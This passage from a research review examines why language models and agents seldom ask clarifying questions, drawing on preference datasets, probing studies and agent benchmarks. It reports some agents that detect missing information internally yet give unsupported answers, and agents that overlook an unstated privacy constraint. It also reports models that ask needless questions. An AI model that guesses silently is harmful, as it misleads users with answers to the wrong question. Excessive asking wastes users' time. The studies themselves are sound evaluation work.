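HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, most clearly supports the idea that raters prefer answers. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on it may learn to avoid any uncertainty. Even in HH-RLHF, raters seem to have disliked vague questions more than specific ones. The two Chatbot Arena results point in opposite directions, and only 7 of the 22 traits measured there had a statistically clear effect. In the Tülu 3 data, asking about missing information made a response more likely to win.

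These are correlations, and some of the smaller ones may be due to chance. The method also compared the responses without using the prompts, so it mostly can't distinguish questions the user needed from pointless ones.

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found a similarly weak effect in 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. On a scale from −1 to 1, ending with a follow-up question scored −0.03, compared with −0.05 for admitting limits or uncertainty and +0.10 for sounding confident. The follow-up questions probably include polite offers of more help, which are not clarifying questions.

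Model judges may be harsher on clarifying questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a model judge score responses to underspecified prompts from 0 to 10. Responses that answered several readings of the prompt averaged 8.48, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. They also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, which uses a model as judge. On six of these, the prompt was underspecified and one of the competing models asked for clarification. The model that asked lost in five of the six cases.

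Six cases is a very small sample, and the scored responses differed in more than their strategy. A general preference for longer responses could also explain part of the gap, since clarifying questions are usually short. In MultiPref, Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo favoured the more verbose response slightly more strongly than human raters did (0.38, against 0.30 to 0.37).

### Questions that deserve a low score

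Raters have good reason to penalise needless questions, which waste the user's time. Ta and colleagues found that the reasoning model K2-Think V2 often reached the right answer but still received a strongly negative reward because it took so many turns. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length, received close to the best possible reward.

Researchers who design rewards for asking build in similar penalties. In *When and What to Ask*, a model that is still asking questions on the last turn loses 2.0, twice as much as for a wrong answer. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) counts wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions as separate sources of dissatisfaction. It reduces the penalty for irrelevant questions early in a conversation, since a flat penalty would push models towards making assumptions. The penalty for each one is

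1 ÷ κ^(number of hidden preferences − number revealed so far),

where κ is roughly the number of ways to read each unclear point. With κ = 2 and three hidden preferences, an irrelevant question costs 1/8 at the start and 1 after the user has revealed everything.

A single rater can't easily tell which clarifying questions are needless. Someone who thinks only of soccer will find it pointless to be asked which kind of football they mean. The question is needless for that person, but it helps users who mean another sport. Developers can detect such cases by collecting several ratings of each question and keeping the disagreements, which an agreement filter would discard. Clearer instructions might also help, since raters asked to look for a second reading of a prompt can often find one without seeing the rest of the conversation.

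### Would models guess even if nothing were filtered?

They could, because training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. The 7-point effect in HH-RLHF means that direct advice beats a clarifying question in about 53.5% of comparisons, if all else is equal. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a difference in reward of only 0.14. But preference training raises the reward as far as its penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model allows. In the ideal case,

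new odds of asking = old odds × e^(−0.14/β),

where β is the strength of that penalty. Suppose the model asked half the time before preference training. With β = 1, it would ask 47% of the time afterwards. With β = 0.1, it would ask 20% of the time. No ambiguous prompt has to leave the data for this to happen.

The calculation assumes that the reward model penalises questions by the same small amount on every prompt. If it has learned to favour questions when information is missing, as the Tülu 3 result suggests is possible, then by the same calculation the language model would ask more on those prompts. Ordinary labels can therefore make a model ask more or less, depending on the dataset. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) also attributes models' tendency to treat ambiguous questions as clear to current reward signals, but measuring how often models ask isn't enough to separate that cause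 from the others.

The effects of filtering and labelling also depend on each other. If single-turn labels favour answers, a developer who stopped filtering but kept those labels might see no increase in clarifying questions. Switching to labels based on simulated replies while keeping the filter might not increase them either, because only clear requests would remain, and every tie on those is decided in favour of the direct answer.

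## Whether models recognise ambiguity that they do not mention

A model that has stopped asking clarifying questions may still recognise when a request is unclear. A simple test is to give it the same requests twice, once to answer and once to judge whether they are clear.

### Asking models to judge

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie tested this with 1,000 trivia questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 have several readings and 425 have one. They first had ten models answer the questions normally. In a separate test, they gave each model a definition of ambiguity and asked it to label every question as ambiguous or unambiguous.

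The models rarely asked clarifying questions when answering. Seven of the ten answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the other three answered between 86% and 93%. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, in 4.9% of its responses to ambiguous questions, but it did so slightly more often (5.4%) when the question was clear. When judging whether questions were ambiguous, eight of the ten models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but don't show it.

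The models certainly didn't show it. Whether they knew is less certain, because most of them also called many of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that always says "ambiguous" would label every ambiguous question correctly. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging a model's accuracy on ambiguous questions with its accuracy on clear ones, so always giving the same label scores 50%. The last column but one is calculated from the paper's figures:

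| Model | Ambiguous questions labelled correctly (%) | Clear questions labelled correctly (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Asked about ambiguous questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 69.6 | 62 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 48.2 | 62 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 58.6 | 60 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 38.1 | 59 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 50.8 | 56 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 94.1 | 55 | 0.5 |
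| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 38.4 | 54 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 39.5 | 52 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0 | 36.7 | 52 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 31.8 | 51 | 1.9 |

The average is 56%, slightly above chance. The dataset also includes versions of the ambiguous questions with the missing detail filled in. GPT-4o called 80% of the original questions ambiguous, but also 65% of the rewritten ones. These models could recognise ambiguity to some extent, but much less than the 60–80% figures suggest.

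AmbigQA may understate how well the models recognise ambiguity. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) note in *CLAM* that, according to AmbigQA's creators, many of its ambiguities become apparent only after reading Wikipedia. When Su and Cardie supplied Wikipedia passages, balanced accuracy rose for nine of the ten models, to an average of 60%. Yet the models asked for clarification even less often, apparently because the passages made the questions look answerable. None asked for it on more than 2.4% of the ambiguous questions.

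A model that correctly labels a question as ambiguous may not have noticed the ambiguity while answering it, because the instruction to judge the question may make it look for readings it wouldn't otherwise consider. The models also gave different reasons than people did for calling a question ambiguous. They more often cited names that several people or things share, and less often an unclear scope, such as whether "fighting in WWI" means the whole war or one battle. A model that is wrong about why a question is ambiguous would probably ask the wrong clarifying question.

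The count of clarifying questions is also inexact. The model that classified GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions found an answer in 99.5% of them, a clarifying question in 0.3% and a refusal in none. But it classified only 91.7% as an answer and nothing else, which is inconsistent with those figures. The true rate of asking could therefore be higher than 0.3%, though probably no higher than about 8%.

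All the models in the table predate 2026. Newer ones may behave differently, and He and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol asked clarifying questions too often when it was given only the conversation.

### Does an instruction bring the questions back?

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar made an easier test in 2022 by replacing a name or noun in each of 200 trivia questions with something vaguer. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 almost never asked what the vague word referred to. But after the researchers showed it a few questions labelled as ambiguous or unambiguous, the probability it gave to the label "ambiguous" reliably distinguished ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones.

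The CLAM method used this probability to decide when to ask. If a question seemed ambiguous, CLAM added a sentence saying that a clarifying question was needed and had the model continue from there. A second model with access to the original question then replied as the user. The scores below are accuracies on a mixture of clear and ambiguous questions, with 20% deducted from a correct answer if the model had asked needlessly.

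| Method | Adjusted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 34.25 |
| Instruction to ask if the question is ambiguous | 37.50 |
| Always ask | 48.25 |
| CLAM | 54.40 |

The plain instruction produced only about a sixth of CLAM's gain, because the model still rarely asked clarifying questions. The same model did much better when deciding whether to ask was a separate step from answering.

Kuhn and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3, which had only been pretrained. When the prompt required a clarifying question, they judged its questions correct in 97%, 99% and 92% of cases on three datasets. The fine-tuned version scored 84%, 99% and 95%. Pretraining alone had therefore taught the model to write simple clarifying questions, before any filtering of fine-tuning prompts could affect it. The researchers suspected that models rarely ask because their training data contains few dialogues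 with clarifying questions, but they didn't test this.

Two years later, *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reported much worse results on a broader benchmark of about 12,000 questions. These cover eight kinds of ambiguity, including unfamiliar names, contradictory instructions, and missing times or places. On average, ChatGPT was right about whether a question was ambiguous 54% of the time, and the smaller models called most questions ambiguous. Adding examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning helped little. Human evaluators found only about half of ChatGPT's clarifying questions helpful, even with the best prompt (53%).

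The type of question explains some of this difference. In CLAM's trivia questions, the ambiguity is easy to see because "she" appears with no name before it. CLAMBER's pronoun questions came from pairs of nearly identical sentences in which the verb can determine whether the pronoun is clear, and in one test ChatGPT judged 51% of these questions correctly. When a question lacked a personal detail, a time, a place or something else the answer depended on, ChatGPT's unhelpful clarifying questions were most often about the wrong aspect. So a model that can ask "Who is she?" may still miss a less obvious ambiguity.

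More recent models also vary in how well they respond to an instruction to ask for clarification. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that accept images, each with about 8 billion parameters, on ambiguous questions such as "What is the man holding?" for a picture with several men. By default, the models almost never asked for clarification. When instructed to ask in such cases, Qwen3-VL did so for 44% of the ambiguous questions.

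The researchers then tried steering, which changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text and images. They calculated the average difference between the activations for clarifying questions and for direct guesses, then added it to the model's activations while it was writing. Steering alone raised Qwen3-VL's rate of asking to only 3%, but steering and the instruction together raised it to 92%.

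The combination also produced questions about clear pictures, so Riedler and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict ambiguity from Qwen3-VL's activations and used it to steer the models towards or away from asking. The share of inputs handled appropriately rose from 59% to 77% across the three models and two datasets, one of which rewarded answering for each possible object instead of asking. Shaikh and colleagues also found, with GPT-3.5, that getting a model to ask more was easier than getting it to ask at the right times.

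### Signals inside the model

A model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reflect. Researchers look for it with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), probes separated ambiguous from clear AmbigQA questions with 91% to 95% accuracy in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes were far more accurate than the judgments in Su and Cardie's study, although the two studies used different models.

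If the clear questions were AmbigQA's own rewrites, which add details such as a year, some of the probe's accuracy could come from detecting the extra words. But the researchers also changed the activations of a few of the neurons the probe relied on most, and this shifted responses from direct answers towards abstention. Those neurons can therefore affect what the model does, whether or not they represent ambiguity.

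Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied pretrained models before and after further training, which bears more directly on filtering. Their prompts were impossible problems in mathematics and code, such as finding the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. They measured probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen impossible problem a higher score than a randomly chosen solvable one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

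The average AUC was 0.94 across 11 finished models and about 0.98 for mathematics in six base models. The signal was therefore present before fine-tuning and still strong after fine-tuning on ordinary prompts. It was weaker on grade-school word problems of matched length, a more familiar kind of task, where the AUC was 0.80. Impossible problems are also a much narrower category than ambiguous requests, because a formal rule decides whether a problem has an answer.

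A model could have this signal and still answer if something else outweighs it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares token scores just before a model writes its first token. It takes the highest score for any token that starts an ordinary answer and subtracts the highest score for any token that starts an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference means that the model leans towards answering.

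In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The parts of the model that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. These results are consistent with a model that detects missing information and answers anyway, but they don't show which training data made the push towards answering so strong.

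### Training on a single problem

If a model can still recognise ambiguity, a small amount of training might be enough to make it use that ability. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested this by training on one problem without an answer key. The problem asks for the cost of a 36-minute call from a payphone and says that "that price" drops to $0.20 per minute after 16 minutes, but it never gives the initial price.

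The experiment used two copies of the same Qwen3 reasoning model. The teacher copy stayed fixed and received a two-sentence instruction to answer if the information was sufficient and abstain if it wasn't. The student copy received only the problem and was trained to behave more like the teacher, so that it would abstain without the instruction. This is called self-distillation because the model learns from a prompted version of itself.

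The student wrote an attempt at the problem, and at each token the method compared the two copies' predictions for what should come next. The quantity it reduced was

loss = average over attempts of (1/T) × Σₜ Dₜ,

where T is the number of tokens in the attempt and

Dₜ = Σᵥ p(v) × ln(p(v) ÷ q(v)).

Here p(v) is the student's probability that the next token is v, given the problem and the attempt so far, and q(v) is the teacher's probability, given the same text plus the instruction. Dₜ is zero when the two copies assign the same probabilities, and large when the student assigns high probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher.

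In an invented example, the student reaches a point where it can either make up the first price or stop. It gives these options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Then Dₜ = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.53, and training shifts the student towards stopping. On a solvable problem the student and teacher mostly agree, so there is little to learn. The attempts are the student's own, so the comparison happens at the points where it starts to guess.

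Li and Gu made ten updates, each based on 32 attempts at the payphone problem. They then tested the student, without the instruction, on 404 unanswerable and 340 solvable questions in mathematics, history and science. The table shows the results for the version with 4 billion parameters.

| Qwen3-4B | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions (%) | Correct answers to solvable questions (%) | False abstention on solvable questions (%) |
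|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.0 | 90.6 | 0.0 |
| Instruction only, no training | 74.8 | 90.3 | 0.6 |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7 | 90.0 | 0.9 |
| Trained on 672 unanswerable problems | 83.4 | 89.1 | 1.2 |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1 | 87.1 | 3.2 |
| Trained on the payphone problem with the first price restored | 45.8 | 90.3 | 0.0 |

One problem raised correct abstention by 39 percentage points, more than the instruction alone did. By comparison, a 10% share of unanswerable problems in the experiment by Shi and colleagues was about 4,000 problems. The method worked about as well with an 8-billion-parameter model, raising abstention from 47.8% to 85.9%. It worked less well with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, raising abstention from 53.5% to 64.1%, while the instruction alone reached 69.6%.

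However, false abstentions on solvable questions also rose, from none to 3.2% (about 11 of the 340), and correct answers fell by 3.5 points. Li and Gu report that extended training on one problem increases false abstention on hard science questions, where a gap in the model's knowledge resembles a missing premise. Part of the improvement on unanswerable questions may therefore come from the model abstaining more often in general.

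### Was the missing price responsible?

The last row of the table is the most important control. Li and Gu restored the sentence that gives the first price, $0.25 per minute, and changed nothing else. With that price, the call costs $8. Training on this version left abstention at 45.8%, slightly below where it started, so the gain did not come from payphones, arithmetic or the training procedure alone.

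Other solvable problems gave less conclusive results. Training on an algebra problem or a non-mathematical question about a policy left abstention at about 50%. But training on a simple problem about picking apples raised it by 14 points to 60.9%, even though the problem had no missing information. Li and Gu count this as another failed control, but it is closer to a partial success. The student copying the teacher's shorter reasoning could explain the gain, but training on the solvable payphone problem also shortened reasoning on unanswerable questions, from about 4,500 tokens to 2,100, without increasing abstention.

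The result doesn't depend on the payphone problem. Li and Gu tried six other problems from their unanswerable set, and four of them raised abstention to between 80% and 83%. Abstention averaged 76.7% with five short non-mathematical prompts, such as one asking which option someone chose under an unstated rule. Even a request to answer "a general question", with no question supplied, raised it to 76.2%.

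The two remaining problems from the unanswerable set had almost no effect. One gives the angles of a triangle as multiples of the smallest and asks for the largest, and the other asks for the smallest possible number of gold coins. Despite their labels, both can be answered as written (90 degrees and 155 coins), so there was little reason for the teacher to abstain, which left little abstention for the student to copy. Their weak effect therefore supports the claim that the training effect depends on missing information.

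### What changed inside the model

Li and Gu fitted linear probes to the original model's activations and tested them on new mathematics problems. The probes separated solvable from unanswerable problems with an average AUC of 0.957 across layers. Without refitting, the same probes scored 0.955 on the trained model. By this measure, training neither created nor improved the model's ability to detect missing information.

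They also checked whether the model mentioned the gap in its written reasoning. Before training, it did so on 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions but then gave an unsupported answer to 135 of these (42.7%). After training, it mentioned the gap on 356 and gave an unsupported answer to 16 of these (4.5%).

So the model also mentioned gaps more often, even though the probes detected no change. If it had still mentioned them on only 316 questions, the lower rate of unsupported answers would account for about 120 of the roughly 160 extra abstentions. The remaining 40 or so came with the increase in mentions. For example, one test question was "What is its oscillation frequency?", with no indication of what "it" is. The original model mentioned the vague wording but decided the question must be about magnetic resonance, whereas the trained model concluded that it couldn't tell.

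### What fast recovery implies

The model must already have had most of the ability to find missing information. Ten training updates on a phone bill problem can't have taught it to do this in history and graduate physics, and all the guidance came from the same model with two extra sentences in its prompt. When these Qwen3 models failed to point out missing premises, it was mainly because they weren't inclined to, rather than because they couldn't find them.

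That doesn't rule out filtering as a cause. Qwen3's training data isn't public, and a filter that removed unclear prompts could have helped to produce the original habit of guessing. Even if a default is easy to change, it affects every user until someone changes it. The result also might not hold for a model that has lost the ability, because the teacher would guess too and the student would learn nothing from copying it. Li and Gu acknowledge this limit for models that can't follow an instruction to abstain.

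Abstaining is also easier than asking a useful question. A model can abstain on the payphone problem just by recognising that it can't work out the cost. To ask a good question, it must identify the first price as the missing fact and judge that the user is likely to know it. The trained model could sometimes identify what was missing. When a problem asked for the cost of six weeks of physical therapy at $125 per hour, it replied that the number of sessions per week and their length were missing, which is nearly a clarifying question.

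Unlike a calculation with a missing fact, a request for "the giants" requires the model to think of two teams and decide whether both are likely. The weak judgments on AmbigQA and the unhelpful questions in *CLAMBER* suggest that some models lacked part of this ability, at least when those studies tested them. Asking isn't always enough. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) found that recent agents usually asked about the right kind of ambiguity in company accounts but gave the intended answer at most 44% of the time.

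Li and Gu's method could also test whether models ask clarifying questions. Researchers could instruct the teacher to ask when a request has two likely readings, train the student on a few such requests, and have a simulated user reply to its questions. They could do this with two copies of a model, one fine-tuned on filtered prompts and one on unfiltered prompts, and compare how quickly each learned to ask and how often its questions led to the right answer. If the filtered copy caught up within a few updates, it would have lost little more than the habit of asking.

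## How models and agents respond to underspecified tasks in benchmarks

The newest models can ask useful questions when instructed to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026. The test used 100 software jobs adapted from the freelance site Upwork, where clients had paid at least $4,000 for each job. Each agent got an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna, without limit. It then wrote the software without further help. In a separate run, it answered questions about what the client wanted.

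| Model | Jobs that passed every test (%) | Score on the client's requirements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 87.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 84.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 | 78.1 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54 | 76.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 49 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 | 71.8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39 | 73.2 |

To measure how much the questions helped, the researchers also tested two of the models with no chance to ask and with the complete requirements from the start. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the jobs when it couldn't ask, 49% when it could, and 75% with the complete requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking therefore closed 62% of the gap between having no chance to ask and having the complete requirements for Luna, and 52% for GLM.

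The instructions told every agent to clarify important details, so these figures measure ability, not how often GPT-6 Astra would ask by default. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in routine gaps from context and asks "when the answer could change the outcome", but gives no score for this.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring default behaviour. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, each in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model's tools and manages its context). Each of the 48 tasks had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or a constraint was ambiguous or missing.

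Agents asked for clarification in about 14% of runs on the incomplete versions of the tasks. The rate was 26.6% in a harness called NullClaw and 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Average rates varied more between harnesses than between models, though NullClaw accounts for most of the difference.

How often agents asked also depended on what was missing. The published results imply that they asked in at least 24% of runs when the goal was missing, but in at most about 10% when a constraint was missing. For instance, a scheduling task might no longer say which private data the agent must leave alone. When a constraint was missing, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions (77.0%). But only 4.7% of runs respected the missing constraint, and none both respected it and finished the task. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists,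 so a missing constraint is a harder test than a request with an obvious gap.

### Removing details from long tasks

Pu and colleagues built *LHAW* to measure how much performance agents lose when a detail disappears, and how much they regain by asking. A language model first lists the details in a complete task. It gives each one a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how critical it is, and another for how easily an agent could guess it. The details are then ranked by

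priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

A critical detail that an agent could half guess scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, while one that nobody could guess scores 1. For the published benchmark, the researchers deleted one or two details per task. Their method can also replace a detail with vague words such as "the file". They report that vague wording can be harder for agents than deletion because it often leads agents to make a confident wrong assumption.

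Next, they ran agents on each altered task to see whether the deletion mattered. Of the 285 tasks they kept, 121 were "outcome-critical", meaning the agents always failed. Another 94 had mixed results, and 70 were "benign", because the agents reliably worked out what was missing.

The agents could call a tool to put questions to a simulated user, a language model that had the original task and the deleted details. It answered questions about those details and told the agent to use its best judgement on everything else.

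The table shows how often a model succeeded at least once in three attempts. MCP-Atlas tests whether models can use external tools and services, and SWE-Bench Pro tests whether they can repair real software.

| Benchmark and model | Complete task (%) | Details removed (%) | Details removed, can ask (%) | Trials with a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
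| MCP-Atlas: GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| MCP-Atlas: Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63 |
| MCP-Atlas: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
| MCP-Atlas: Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: Gemini 3 Pro | 93 | 69 | 73 | 12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: Gemini 3 Flash | 87 | 73 | 72 | 0 |

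On MCP-Atlas, asking clarifying questions recovered between 43% and 67% of the performance lost to missing details. On TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, it added only 4 to 7 percentage points. The 100 altered tasks on SWE-Bench Pro came from 75 originals, so GPT-5.2's 91% there doesn't mean that it did better with details missing.

Pu and colleagues then had a language model look for faults in the trials where an agent had asked a question. It found unnecessary questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's trials, compared with 8% to 22% for the other models. It found that Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31% of its trials and Gemini 3 Pro in 27%.

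The Gemini models were not far from the rest, since the two Claude models also asked too little in 25% of their trials and GPT-5.2 in 21%. These figures leave out every trial in which the agent asked nothing, even though that is the most extreme form of asking too little. Gemini 3 Flash asked nothing in half of its MCP-Atlas trials and all of its SWE-Bench Pro trials.

The number of questions Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked depended on how its instructions described the user. Across 300 MCP-Atlas trials, it asked 186 questions with the ordinary instructions, 266 when an added note described a user sitting beside it and waiting to help, and 124 when the note described a busy executive. Asking questions raised its score for partial progress by 16.7 points with the executive note, compared with 23.3 points with the ordinary instructions, but the gain per question was about the same.

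### Gaps that appear during the work

In *LHAW*, an agent can sometimes tell from the request that information is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), most gaps become visible only after the agent has started the task. In one database task, the agent must count the "quick pit stops" in motor races, and it has to look through the data to find that nothing defines "quick". Each of the 300 tasks has three to five such gaps, and an agent must resolve all of them to pass.

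The researchers counted the share of gaps an agent asked about (recall) and the share of its questions that addressed a real gap (precision). They combined the two as

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its score is 14.5%.

| Model | Database tasks passed (%), complete → must ask | Gaps asked about (%) | Software tasks passed (%), complete → must ask | Gaps asked about (%) |
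|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 → 39 | 61 | 69 → 9 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 → 35 | 59 | 85 → 5 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 → 17 | 23 | 67 → 1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86 → 5 | 14 | 67 → 2 | 24 |

The problem looks worse in the pass rates than in recall. An agent with an independent 60% chance of catching each gap would catch all four in a task only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Even by recall, though, the OpenAI models missed about three-quarters of the gaps or more.

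In *LHAW*, by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked more than any other model. The two benchmarks tested different versions, so a change in training could explain this, but the tasks also differ. When Trinh and colleagues took away Claude Opus 4.6's access to the database, leaving it only the written request, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A model may be good at spotting gaps in a request but poor at stopping mid-task to ask about something it has just found.

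The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model, with a reward based on Ask-F1. The trained model asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other.

### Deep research agents

A deep research agent searches the web or academic papers in many steps and writes a long report with citations. Wen and colleagues made incomplete versions of questions from three benchmarks, based on the omissions they had found in researchers' first queries. They sorted the agents' responses by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no awareness that anything was missing.

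The table covers the versions with the most information removed. The last column shows how well the report met the needs expressed in the complete question, from 0 to 100.

| Agent and benchmark | Asked (%) | Stated an assumption (%) | No awareness (%) | Score, complete → incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with tools: ResearchQA | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 | 61.0 → 21.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools: ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9 | 13.9 | 73.1 | 52.4 → 37.7 |
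| GPT-5.4 with tools: DeepResearch Bench | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 | 39.1 → 21.4 |
| DR Tulu-8B: ResearchQA | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 | 79.1 → 29.4 |
| DR Tulu-8B: ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0 | 12.9 | 86.1 | 47.7 → 30.8 |
| DR Tulu-8B: DeepResearch Bench | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 45.7 → 25.8 |
| Tongyi-DR: ResearchQA | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 | 84.0 → 33.4 |
| Tongyi-DR: ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5 | 15.5 | 84.0 | 43.8 → 20.7 |
| Tongyi-DR: DeepResearch Bench | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 | 43.1 → 25.9 |

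Scores fell by 26% to 65%, but citations supported the agents' claims about as often as before. The reports answered a different question from the one the user had in mind, which a reader might not notice at first.

On ResearchQA, GPT-5.4 asked clarifying questions more often when the prompt lacked more details. It asked in 1.7% of cases when only the scope (the period, place or population) was missing, and in 18.1% when every kind of detail was missing. Its questions got no reply, and if the grader scored them like any other response, GPT-5.4 lost marks each time it asked.

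In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, responses that stated an assumption lost more quality than responses that showed no awareness of the gap. Stating the assumption didn't necessarily cause the loss. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, and large gaps are hard to fill by guessing. In one case, the complete question asked how temperature affects the traps of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches worms. When the incomplete version said only "a fungus", DR Tulu explained that it would cover two kinds of fungal structure, and its score fell from 75 to 25. The explanation would at least have let a user correct the assumption, but the score doesn't measure that benefit.

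### Measuring regret over a whole conversation

An agent can reach the right answer and still waste the user's time. Ta and colleagues account for both in RegretBench, which gives each conversation a reward:

reward = 1 for the right reading (0 for a wrong one) − cost of the model's tokens − penalties.

The penalties cover such things as questions that don't help to separate the possible readings. Regret is the reward of a reference strategy minus the model's reward. To compare easy and hard requests, the researchers divide it by the amount that good questions could have added:

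normalised regret = regret ÷ (reference reward − reward of the best immediate answer).

A score of 0 matches the reference strategy, and a score of 1 is no better than answering immediately.

One of their examples is a question about a contestant who could be either a man or a woman. The useful clarification is which of the two the user means. Here is how the scoring would work with invented costs:

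| What the model does | Chance of the right reading | Costs and penalties | Average reward | Regret | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which contestant, then answers | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks about the year first, then which contestant | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Guesses | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |

The main test used questions about facts, with a cooperative simulated user and at most five questions per conversation. These are some of the results:

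| Model | Right reading (%) | Average questioning turns | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9 | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3 | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75.4 | 1.16 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 77.4 | 1.18 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5 | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1 | 0.002 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5 | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

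Llama 4 Scout found the right reading about as often as GPT-4.1 but used almost twice as many turns, so by this measure it did little better than an immediate guess. K2-V2 almost never asked questions, while K2-Think V2 asked so many that it did far worse than if it had guessed. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved less than half of the gain possible with good questions, partly because the reference strategy uses a list of possible readings that the models aren't given.

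RegretBench tested three models both with and without written reasoning. Reasoning slightly reduced the number of turns for Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V4 Flash and slightly increased it for Qwen 3.5 Flash. These mixed results don't match the clear drops in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues saw after reasoning training, but RegretBench uses only requests whose ambiguity is visible in the question.

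Less helpful simulated users made the models do worse. When the user contradicted itself, Qwen 3.5 Flash's average number of turns rose from 1.07 to 2.33, and its reward fell from 0.57 to 0.40.

### Inferring what users leave out

The best response to an incomplete request is often to work out what the user meant. A model can be good at this and bad at asking clarifying questions, or the reverse.

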